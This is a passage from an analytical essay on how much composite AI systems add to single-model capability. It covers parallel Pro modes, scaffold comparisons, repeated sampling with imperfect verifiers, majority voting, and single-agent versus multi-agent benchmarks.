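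The uplift seems to have grown between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Parallel runs may help stronger models more, but OpenAI may also have used more computation for the later Pro modes. We can't separate the two effects without knowing how much it used.

This calculation is partly circular because the "single-model" trend includes composite systems. Epoch AI estimated the growth of 14 points a year from 13 record-setting releases, and five of those are Pro modes. Excluding the Pro modes makes little difference. A straight line through the 11 releases that would then have set records rises by about 13 points a year, which would lengthen the lead of GPT-5.5 Pro from 79 days to about 84.

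An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Epoch AI's results page *GPT-5 Pro* shows that the model, which runs GPT-5 in parallel, solved 18% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, against 10% for GPT-5. It scored 32% against 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but 20% against 22% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Most of the benefit came on some kinds of problem, and the overall index barely changed.

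Setting the two formulas equal puts the Pro modes on the same scale as the 2023 survey and gives $G = r^{u/g}$. With $r = 15$, the 3.0-point uplift of GPT-5.5 Pro corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.8, far below the survey's gains of 6 to 26. Davidson and colleagues mostly took each gain from a test on which the component's developers had claimed an improvement, and many of the plain models in their comparisons didn't reason at length before answering. GPT-5.5 already reasons at length, so parallel runs have less to add.

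### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

Pro modes show the gain from parallel runs but not from a better scaffold. Researchers measure the scaffold's effect by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it, and their results appear to conflict.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tasks such as coding, web browsing and scientific work. Most of its benchmarks have results for a general-purpose scaffold and for one built for that benchmark. In December 2025, the leaderboard's team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, the company's commercial scaffold, than in the team's standard one. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper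 from its code and data.

In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial scaffolds would lengthen the time horizons it measures for models. It compared Claude Code on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex on GPT-5 with its own default scaffolds for those models. Epoch AI reported how much the scaffold affects results on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark.

Two other studies from 2026 varied both the scaffold and the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning, with three attempts at each. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three open-source scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro.

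| Comparison | Effect on performance | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues: specialist against general scaffold | higher accuracy in most cases | up to about 100 times cheaper at equal accuracy |
| *CORE-Bench is solved*: Opus 4.5 in Claude Code against the standard scaffold | 78% against 42% | not given |
| METR: commercial scaffolds against its own | no significant difference | same token budget at first |
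| Epoch AI: switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified | up to 11% for GPT-5, 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking | not given |
| Starace: best against worst of three scaffolds | 3 to 28 points, depending on model and difficulty | fivefold range in cost per correct answer on harder questions, across all models |
| Vats and Golev: three coding scaffolds | 0 to 8 points | up to 40 times the tokens per solved task |

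### Why the results differ

The largest numbers in the table are for token use. A scaffold can waste a lot of computation on rereading files or repeating failed commands and still finish the task. Vats and Golev found roughly this pattern, with a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task but success rates so close that only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. An efficient scaffold improves the score only if the token budget would otherwise run out. METR's comparison could not show such a saving because METR allowed up to 8 million tokens per run for Opus 4.5 and up to 16 million for GPT-5. When METR raised the limit to 32 million for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the time horizon barely changed.

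Opus 4.5 in Claude Code gained 36 points on CORE-Bench but nothing measurable on METR's tasks, so differences in accuracy need another explanation. METR resampled its results many times to see how often one scaffold would come out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's default scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat the default in only 14.5%, so if anything it was worse.

The choice of baseline probably explains much of this. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and continues. The CORE-Bench team compared it with CORE-Agent, a scaffold with more detailed instructions. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, below the 51% scored by its predecessor, Opus 4.1. One of the team's hypotheses is that instructions that helped weaker models hindered a stronger one. If so, much of the 36-point gain came from dropping those instructions, and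 a forecaster who counted all of it as uplift over a single model would overstate the lead.

The CORE-Bench team also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code. Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points *worse* in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, while Sonnet 4.5 did 18 points better. METR's result is evidence against a large general benefit from such tuning, but its tasks are different and it tested only one Claude model. The interaction between model and scaffold matters for trend lines as well. Between Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, the CORE-Bench score fell by 9 points in CORE-Agent and rose by more than 35 in Claude Code. Somebody extrapolating from those two models could conclude that progress had reversed or that it had nearly finished the benchmark, depending on the scaffold. (After the team corrected grading errors, Opus 4.5 in Claude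 Code reached 95%. That figure isn't comparable with the 42%, which dates from before the corrections.)

METR's default scaffold for GPT-5, Triframe, runs an advisor, several parallel agents that propose actions and several more that rate them. It is a composite system by the rule of counting sequences, so METR's published horizon for GPT-5 isn't a single-model measurement. The comparison with Codex therefore shows only that two elaborate scaffolds did not differ significantly, and a real difference may have gone undetected. The METR researcher who ran the comparison doubted that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex would more than double the horizon, but even one doubling would equal about four months of progress at the recent pace.

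Starace's 28-point gap needs a similar correction. On the harder questions, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate planning, acting and rating roles. The gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures cuts it to 14 points. The ReAct loop also had different tools, including a web browser where the other two scaffolds had web search. Those two scaffolds improved Opus 4.7's odds of success by nearly the same amount despite their quite different structures, so the tools may account for much of the gap. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off, and an explicit planning step probably helps more when the model can't plan at length by itself.

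Strong models can benefit from better scaffolds too. Epoch AI found that the choice of scaffold changed weaker models' scores more, as Starace had predicted. But once faulty runs were excluded, Opus 4.7 gained at least as much from a better scaffold on the harder questions as Anthropic's smaller models did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained only 6 points. The gain depends on the model and the task, so a figure measured for one pair may not hold for another.

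Specialisation is another reason to expect scaffolds to add less on a broad range of tasks. Gundlach and colleagues compared the general scaffold with others, most of them built for a single benchmark. On GAIA, switching to the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues caution that the specialist scaffolds may be "overfit", meaning that their advantages would not carry over to other work. A broad system made from them would need one for each kind of work. The results also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the alternatives would have looked far better against a general scaffold without tools.

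Some apparent scaffold effects may also come from how an evaluator connects to the model. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that changing only the programming interface moved its score on a customer-service benchmark by 23 percentage points. Although the model and agent design were the same, a gain of that size would look like years of progress on a trend line.

### Why a 100-fold saving isn't a two-year lead

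Gundlach and colleagues point out that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of AI performance about tenfold a year. In the strongest cases, a scaffold makes the same accuracy 100 times cheaper, which is worth roughly two years of progress. The calculation, $\ln 100 / \ln 10 = 2$, is the same as for compute-equivalent gain.

The two-year lead is in price. It doesn't mean that any system can do the task sooner, because a well-funded laboratory could already have paid the higher price.

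To turn the saving into a lead at the frontier, we have to ask what the laboratory could gain by spending the saved money on the same task. Let $s$ be the number of index points that a tenfold increase in spending adds. A 100-fold saving allows two such increases at the old cost, so it is worth $2s$ points, and the lead is

$$L = \frac{2s}{14} \text{ years.}$$

For the 100-fold saving to equal two years, $s$ would have to be 14, so that each tenfold increase in spending added a full year of progress. That might be realistic for somebody using a small, cheap model, who could spend the savings on a much better one. The laboratory that already has the best model can only run it for longer or run more copies, and results from the Pro modes suggest that this adds much less. If GPT-5.5 Pro used ten times the computation of GPT-5.5, then $s$ would be about 3 and the saving would be worth five months.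 If it used 100 times the computation, the saving would be worth about two and a half months.

Both figures rest on assumptions that favor the scaffold. They assume that the best model would also waste 99% of its budget in an ordinary scaffold, although a 100-fold saving was the largest in the data. They also assume that a second tenfold increase in spending helps as much as the first. On a benchmark where extra attempts no longer improve the score, $s$ is zero and the saving gives no lead at the frontier, though it may still matter to companies paying for the work.

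## Why can combining imperfect models raise performance, and what limits the gain?

A model that usually fails at a task may still succeed now and then, so running it many times makes at least one success likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p = 5\%$ and 50 attempts, the chance is 92%. Researchers call the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt *coverage*.

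Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the effect of repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result at the time, from a stronger system, was 43%.

The gain was still far smaller than the formula predicts. If every issue had been equally hard, five attempts would have been enough to pass 56%.

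### Why retries disappoint

Tasks differ in difficulty, and extra attempts don't help with a task the model can never solve. Iyengar (2026) shows this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, using samples published by Brown and colleagues. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems in the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

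Repeated runs of AI agents on METR's tasks also tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, only about 60% of the sets would have done so.

We can use this agreement between runs to estimate how much retries would lengthen a time horizon. Let $S(t)$ be the chance that one run completes a task that takes a human time $t$. In Zhao's model, the chance that $r$ runs all complete it is $S(r^\theta t)$, and the data Zhao cites put $\theta$ at about 0.6. The chance that at least one of four runs succeeds is then

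$$4S(t) - 6S(2^\theta t) + 4S(3^\theta t) - S(4^\theta t).$$

Suppose $S$ is METR's logistic curve, with an 80% horizon one fifth as long as the 50% horizon. The expression then equals 50% at about twice the single-run horizon. Four attempts and a perfect way to pick the best one would therefore roughly double the horizon, equivalent to about four months of progress at the recent pace. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the same four attempts would lengthen the horizon sevenfold, equivalent to 11 months. This rough calculation averages over many models, but it suggests that a forecaster who assumes equally hard tasks could overestimate the lead in months by a factor of nearly three.

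### Picking out the correct answer

Fifty attempts that each have a 5% chance of being correct will probably include a correct answer, but also about 47 wrong ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) pointed out that only a system with a perfect verifier can keep trying until it succeeds. In coding and reasoning, verifiers such as unit tests and AI judges sometimes pass wrong solutions.

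Iyengar derives how much this costs. Suppose a verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and the system submits a random answer from those it accepts. Each attempt has probability $a = \tau p$ of being correct and accepted, and probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$ of being accepted at all. After $k$ attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

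$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^k\right).$$

The bracketed term approaches 1 as $k$ grows, so the formula has a ceiling of $a/s$, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The table shows the result for a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
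| None | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 39% | 80% | 84% |
| 5% | 33% | 51% | 51% |
| 20% | 19% | 21% | 21% |

On a hard task, a verifier that accepts one in 20 wrong answers can cut the success rate from 50 attempts from 92% to 51%. The same verifier would do little harm to a model that succeeds on half its attempts, which could still reach 95%. Verifier errors therefore matter most on hard tasks, which a composite system has to solve early to gain a long lead over single models.

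Verifiers can also reject good work. Iyengar tested an AI verifier on code changes by an agent working on SWE-bench Verified. When the agent had only one attempt per issue, filtering its changes through the verifier lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct changes.

A verifier can miss a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar compared the original tests with a more thorough set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* reported the same pattern in 2024. Perhaps a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler, so simple tests miss them. A strong model also makes fewer mistakes, so its ceiling can be higher even if each mistake is more likely to pass.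 But a forecaster shouldn't assume that a test suite's error rate will stay the same as models improve.

The problem is easier to correct when a verifier gives a score instead of a pass or fail. Iyengar found that, with 16 of 19 scoring models, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed score threshold more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. The pattern disappeared when the threshold was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

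### Voting

Without a verifier, a system can still submit the most common answer. If $n$ independent voters (an odd number) each choose the right one of two options with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

A majority vote among five independent voters is right 68% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favors, even if that answer is wrong. When a question has many possible answers, voting can work at lower accuracy, because a correct answer that appears 30% of the time can still win if the wrong answers are all different.

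More votes can therefore make a system worse. As Iyengar recounts, *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) showed that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of calls grows, if the test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, again with two options. One vote gives 60% accuracy. Five votes give 63%, because accuracy rises more on the easy questions than it falls on the hard ones. With 25 votes, accuracy falls to 58%, and it approaches 50% as more votes are added, because the majority ends up right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one.

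Voting also discards correct answers that are rare. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produces a correct answer to 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote over its answers stays near 43%.

These calculations assume that voters err independently on any given question. A simple way to relax this assumption is to suppose that, with probability $\rho$, all the voters give the same answer, and that otherwise they vote independently. With $p = 60\%$ and $\rho = 0.5$, five voters reach 64% instead of 68%. Even an unlimited number of voters can't exceed 80%, because half the time they all give the same answer, which is right only 60% of the time.

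The models in Iyengar's data mostly fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from combining different models. On MATH, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80. In one of Iyengar's comparisons, mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points, whereas it would have added 5 if their failures were independent. These are small models from 2024, but a larger collection of software agents shows some of the same overlap. All 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

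AI judges also share blind spots. In Iyengar's study of 11,015 wrong answers to problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine barely changed the final success rate. It raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%.

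### Long tasks as chains of steps

A model has more chances to make a mistake on a long task. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If three independent copies vote on every step, a step fails only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 97% of the time.

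This assumes that somebody has split the task into steps, that the software can detect when two answers to a step agree, and that each answer contains everything the next step needs. It also assumes that errors are independent. If the three copies give the same answer 20% of the time for some shared reason, the 97% falls to 80%. A single hard step can lower the success rate further. If the model gets one of the 100 steps right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its success on that step to 35%, so the whole task can succeed at most 35% of the time.

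*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea at a far larger scale. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that wrote all the moves at once had failed beyond five or six disks.

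Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a new call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. The system kept drawing answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and has only one rival, it wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

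With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and $k = 3$, a million steps would succeed 99.9% of the time. Without voting, 1,000 steps at the same error rate would succeed only 37% of the time. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. The required lead $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $n$, so the total number of model calls grows as $n \ln n$.

But Meyerson and colleagues had to deal with shared errors even on this uniform task. The first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Part of the solution was to discard answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were signs of faulty reasoning.

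The experiment is strong evidence that voting can make a long sequence of simple steps reliable. It doesn't show that composite systems outperform single models on the puzzle itself, because a short program can solve it, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They also supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out what the steps were. They leave tasks where the system must find its own plan to future work, though early experiments with multiplying large numbers were promising.

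### Are agents careless or stuck?

How well this method would carry over to ordinary work depends on why agents fail at long tasks. Voting on each step could help a lot if an agent makes occasional random slips, but an agent that lacks a necessary skill would keep failing.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of random slips. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

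$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon and a 99% horizon about 70 times shorter. It fitted METR's original data roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

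In February 2026, Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull, and found that every model's risk of failure per minute seemed to fall as the task went on. Zhao responds that the curve can't establish that the risk falls during a task. If every task has a constant risk per minute but some tasks are riskier than others, the agent fails the risky ones early, and the long tasks it completes are mostly safe ones. The combined curve then looks as if the risk declines. Any logistic curve of METR's kind can be explained this way if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it typically is in METR's data.

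Repeated runs of the same task contain information that the curve lacks. In METR's original data for five leading models, Zhao found that runs agreed too often for the risk within a task to be constant or falling, given several assumptions that the data can't verify. In the revised data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao suggests that the runs may agree because the risk rises as a task goes on, or because human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. The second explanation fits the unanimous runs better, but it is less hopeful for composite systems because it means agents often fail for reasons that another attempt won't fix.

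Whether errors are random or consistent makes a large difference over a month of work. As calculated earlier, a model with a 12-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on steps of three or four minutes, if METR's logistic curve holds at such short lengths. A working month contains about 2,800 of these steps. If the errors are random slips, three votes per step give a 44% chance of completing the month, and five votes give 97%. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon 20 times lower, which here is about ten seconds. The month would then contain about 56,000 steps, but seven votes per step would still give a 98% chance of completing it. Reliability would therefore be fairly cheap to achieve. But a 99% average could also mean that the model always fails on one step in 100. The month would then contain 28 steps that the model can't do, and voting wouldn't fix them.

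### One strong agent or many weak ones?

Extra votes cost money that could instead pay for a stronger agent or a longer run. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) derives when many weak agents beat one strong agent on the same budget.

In their main model, agents answer yes-or-no questions. An agent with edge $\mu$ over chance is right with probability $(1+\mu)/2$, so 60% accuracy is an edge of 0.2. A single agent's edge grows in proportion to $x^\beta$, where $x$ is its compute. If $\beta$ is 0.3, doubling the compute raises the edge by 23%.

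The alternative is a tree of agents. Groups of $b$ agents vote, each group passes its majority answer upward, and the groups' answers are then put to a vote in the same way. The tree is useful because one coordinator can read only a limited number of messages. While the edge is small, each layer multiplies it by

$$\alpha = \gamma\left(\rho + (1-\rho)g_b\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is how reliably messages get through, $\rho$ is the chance that a whole group shares one vote, and $g_b$ is the gain from an independent majority, which is 1.875 for groups of five. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, adding layers pushes the answer towards a coin toss. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the edge grows with the number of agents $N$ as $N^s$, where $s = \ln\alpha / \ln b$. For a large enough budget, the tree beats the single agent when

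$$s > \beta, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \alpha > b^\beta.$$

For groups of five and $\beta = 0.3$, $\alpha$ has to exceed 1.62.

| Message reliability $\gamma$ | Shared votes $\rho$ | $\alpha$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.88 | The tree beats one strong agent |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.45 | The tree improves on its members, but one strong agent does better |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.97 | More layers make the answer worse |

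The middle row is easy to overlook in practice because a developer who compares a team only with one of its members will see an improvement, even though a single agent given the team's total compute would have done better. Liu and colleagues also prove that $s$ can't exceed 0.5 for majority votes of this kind. If quadrupling an agent's compute at least doubles its edge, $\beta$ is 0.5 or more, and a team of weaker agents can't outperform a single agent given the same total compute.

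Liu and colleagues tested the boundary between improvement and collapse only on simulated voters that followed their assumptions. Real agents exchange more than yes-or-no answers, and the growth formula does not apply when the edge is large. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what limits a team than for predicting its score. Finding out how often the condition holds requires measured comparisons of agent teams.

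A good verifier changes the comparison because the system then needs only one correct answer among many attempts. In one of Iyengar's tests on MATH, with a simulated verifier, a budget too small for one attempt by Llama-3-70B allowed three attempts by the 8B model, which reached 36%. At large budgets, using the whole budget for attempts by the 70B model was close to the best choice.

### Where composition should help most

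Given these mechanisms, the lead of composite systems over single models should vary by domain. It should be largest in formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof and one correct proof among thousands of attempts is enough. It should be smaller in software because tests miss some errors. Work without an automatic check, such as the research reports mentioned earlier, should also gain less, and people may disagree about how to divide it.

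How well a method for choosing among answers works can vary sharply even between two sets of questions with definite answers. Iyengar examined a method that adds up the scores of many verifiers and submits the answer with the highest total. It reached 86–93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for AI judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached only about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call. Extra judge calls did not help on MATH-500 but added up to 4.8 points on GPQA.

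A good way to start forecasting the gain in a particular domain is to run the model repeatedly on tasks from that domain. The share of tasks the model never solves limits what sampling can add, and the share of wrong answers that pass the available checks limits how much of that gain a system can use. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time on two kinds of work, one with a perfect checker and one with a checker that passes 20% of wrong answers. With 50 independent attempts, the system would reach 92% success on the first and 21% on the second. If the forecast threshold is 80%, composition could bring the date forward by years for the first kind of work, but the second would still need a better model or a better checker.

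## When do several agents beat one?

Besides voting on an answer, several agents can divide a task, read different documents at the same time and check each other's work. But they use part of their budget on messages, and a message leaves out some of what its sender knows. A team beats a single agent only if it gains more from dividing the work than it loses through communication.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five designs using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

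- **Single:** one agent works alone.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator gives work to three agents over up to five rounds and combines the results.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send each other a limited number of messages.

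The single agent could use tools, so it is more like the agents METR tests to estimate time horizons than like a bare model. The study uses six benchmarks and covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Every design used the same prompts and tools and averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens (fragments of words) per attempt.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
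|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (technical tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
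| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

On Finance Agent, the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, it fell from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative decrease of 70.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%.

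The agents' logs help explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary. In the finance tasks, one agent could read the news while a second searched company filings and a third studied the effects on operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and had too little room to do any of them thoroughly. Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42), so the difference seems to come from whether the work can be split into parts that agents can do at the same time.

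The budgets may not have been fully equal. Centralized teams solved about as many tasks as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per token, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also found no description of a token limit enforced on each attempt. Extra computation would make the teams' losses more striking and their gains less so.

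Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures create. They don't measure failure rates, which differ much less, averaging 53% for single agents, 54% for centralized teams and 63% for independent teams. The independent teams are also a poor guide to ensembles in general, because they don't vote or use a verifier to choose among their answers.

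### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression with 20 parameters to all 260 results. According to this fit, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression is zero at $P = 0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. Below this threshold, extra agents should help. Above it they should hurt, because the single agent leaves little to improve and coordination still costs as much. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of the study, made this saturation effect the title.

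The exact threshold is uncertain. The 0.040 coefficient has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so with the other coefficient held fixed, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average score to 0.7 above it. The −0.236 coefficient also stops being statistically significant ($p = 0.105$) once the analysis accounts for results from the same benchmark being similar, although this test is hard to pass with only six benchmarks.

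Kim and colleagues still call saturation their most robust finding, because the coefficient on the single agent's score remains significant. But that coefficient is positive, which shows that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for teams. This would be true without saturation. Another term that remains significant provides better support, because it suggests that error-prone designs lose more on tasks where a single agent does well.

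In a check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the 45% rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. However, each case had only 20 tasks, and four of the gains were a single extra task. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results also favors the teams.

Random error can look like saturation too. Suppose an agent would normally solve 40% of tasks but happens to solve only 30% in the baseline run. A team that is no better than the agent will then seem to add 10 points. Yang and Shi work out the size of this effect. If $\beta$ is the true slope of the gain against the baseline and $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in measured baselines that reflects real differences, the estimated slope tends towards

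$$\lambda\beta - (1 - \lambda).$$

In the 18 pairs of scores that Kim and colleagues published for these two benchmarks, the best team's gain falls by about 0.4 points for each extra point of single-agent score. Sampling error accounts for roughly 18% of the variance in those scores, so it could produce a slope of almost −0.2 even if there were no saturation. Correcting for sampling error leaves a slope of about −0.3. This is a rough calculation from small samples, but it suggests that saturation is probably real and weaker than it first appears.

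### What the regression can predict

Kim and colleagues' regression explains about 37% of the variation in held-out results (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). A much simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of how agents coordinate add very little to predictions of absolute scores.

The full version is better at ranking designs. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, though, and the regression did worse with new models. It predicted that hybrid teams would score 56% on BrowseComp-Plus and beat the other designs with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team did best with each model.

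A developer could use such a fit to choose a design for a task that resembles the ones in the study. The fit is much less useful for predicting a score on unfamiliar work, and it can't predict dates because time is not one of its variables. It also takes the single agent's score as an input, so a forecaster would have to predict single-agent progress first and then apply a correction that could be positive or negative, depending on the task.

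### One agent with the whole budget

Teams usually use more computation than a single agent, so a fair comparison gives both the same budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, which exclude the prompt and the final answer. They tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for the single agent or the teams to reason usefully.

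With a budget of 500 tokens, the single agent scored 39.0% on average across models and question sets, and the best team, a debate, scored 38.0%. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 60% alone and 66% as a team working in sequence on one set of questions. Tran and Kiela found that Google's interface enforced thinking budgets unreliably and that a team's repeated calls produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal limit, so the team may have thought for longer.

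They also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context and $M$ the messages that a team derives from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal single agent can do anything that a team can do with the messages, because it could write the same messages to itself and ignore everything else.

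But real models often overlook relevant material in a long or cluttered context, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that what an agent takes in from $C$ is more informative than a good set of messages. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up, and occasionally win, when a single agent uses its context badly. The argument also assumes that all the material is in the single agent's context. If a research question needs more documents than one agent can read, a team could have information that the single agent lacks.

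The best-known team built for such work is Anthropic's research system, in which several agents share the work of a research question (*How we built our multi-agent research system*, 2025). Yang and Shi cite it among industrial reports of large gains from systems that use many times as many tokens as a single agent. Kim and colleagues cite a figure of 15 times as many tokens but don't say what the system was compared with. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic itself attributes much of the apparent advantage to the extra computation. Without a comparison to a single agent that uses the same amount of computation, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from dividing the work.

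When cost doesn't matter, a team of agents that wins only by spending more still brings forward the date of broad task performance, provided that a single agent couldn't have used the same tokens equally well. Extending one agent's run eventually stops helping, and several agents may then be the only practical way to use a larger budget. At equal cost, present evidence usually favors a single agent.

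### Agents that talk to customers

All six of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks give an agent a task and leave it to work alone. Yang and Shi tested whether the 45% rule also applies to customer service. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, and another AI model plays the customer. The agent must follow a written policy, and its score depends mainly on whether it leaves the company's database or the customer's device in the correct state.

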